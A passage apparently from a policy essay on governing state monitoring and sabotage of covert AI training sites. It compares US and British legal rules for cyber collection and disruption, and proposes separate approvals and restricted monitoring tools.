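The officials would then start looking for a leak. If random visits covered 25% of such buildings each month, the probability they assign to a leak would rise only to 31%. Frequent routine inspections under a treaty would therefore protect intelligence sources as well as catch violators. Without them, the agency should expect to lose its access soon after it asks for a visit, and it may want to copy what it needs first.

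### Separate approval for monitoring and disruption

American law already treats intelligence collection and covert action differently. Agencies can collect intelligence abroad under standing executive authority. Covert action, which aims to influence events abroad without revealing the American role, requires a written finding by the president and a report to Congress's intelligence committees. The military can run some secret cyber operations under separate rules, but it must notify Congress of sensitive ones within 48 hours.

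A secret directive that President Obama signed in 2012, and that Snowden leaked the next year, separated "cyber collection" from operations meant to have effects. It required the president's approval for any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious retaliation. But it defined collection to include gathering information for future operations, so an agency could map a data centre for later sabotage and still call the work collection. In 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with a classified policy that gave the military more freedom to act.

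Britain has stricter advance checks on spying than on disruption. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant to hack for information generally also needs a senior judge's approval. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister can authorise disruption abroad without that approval, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office reviews it afterwards. Braverman says Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive operations, works within an established legal framework and respects international law. A system for responding to covert AI training would do better to have a judge or another independent reviewer approve disruption in advance, because it is more dangerous than spying.

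Approval to monitor could specify the site, the kinds of records the agency may copy, and an end date. It could also forbid copying a model's parameters. A decision to keep a flaw secret for the operation would still go through the VEP. Disruption would require later approval from a higher authority, with a legal justification, an estimate of harm to the site's other users, and an explanation of why an inspection or a private warning would not work.

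The tools could reflect the same division. If the agency's monitoring software can't change or delete files, an officer who wants to sabotage the site needs new software as well as new approval. That would make it harder for the agency to move from monitoring to sabotage during a crisis without a decision by its own government. It would not reassure the monitored state, which can't inspect the approval papers and knows the agency could replace the software.
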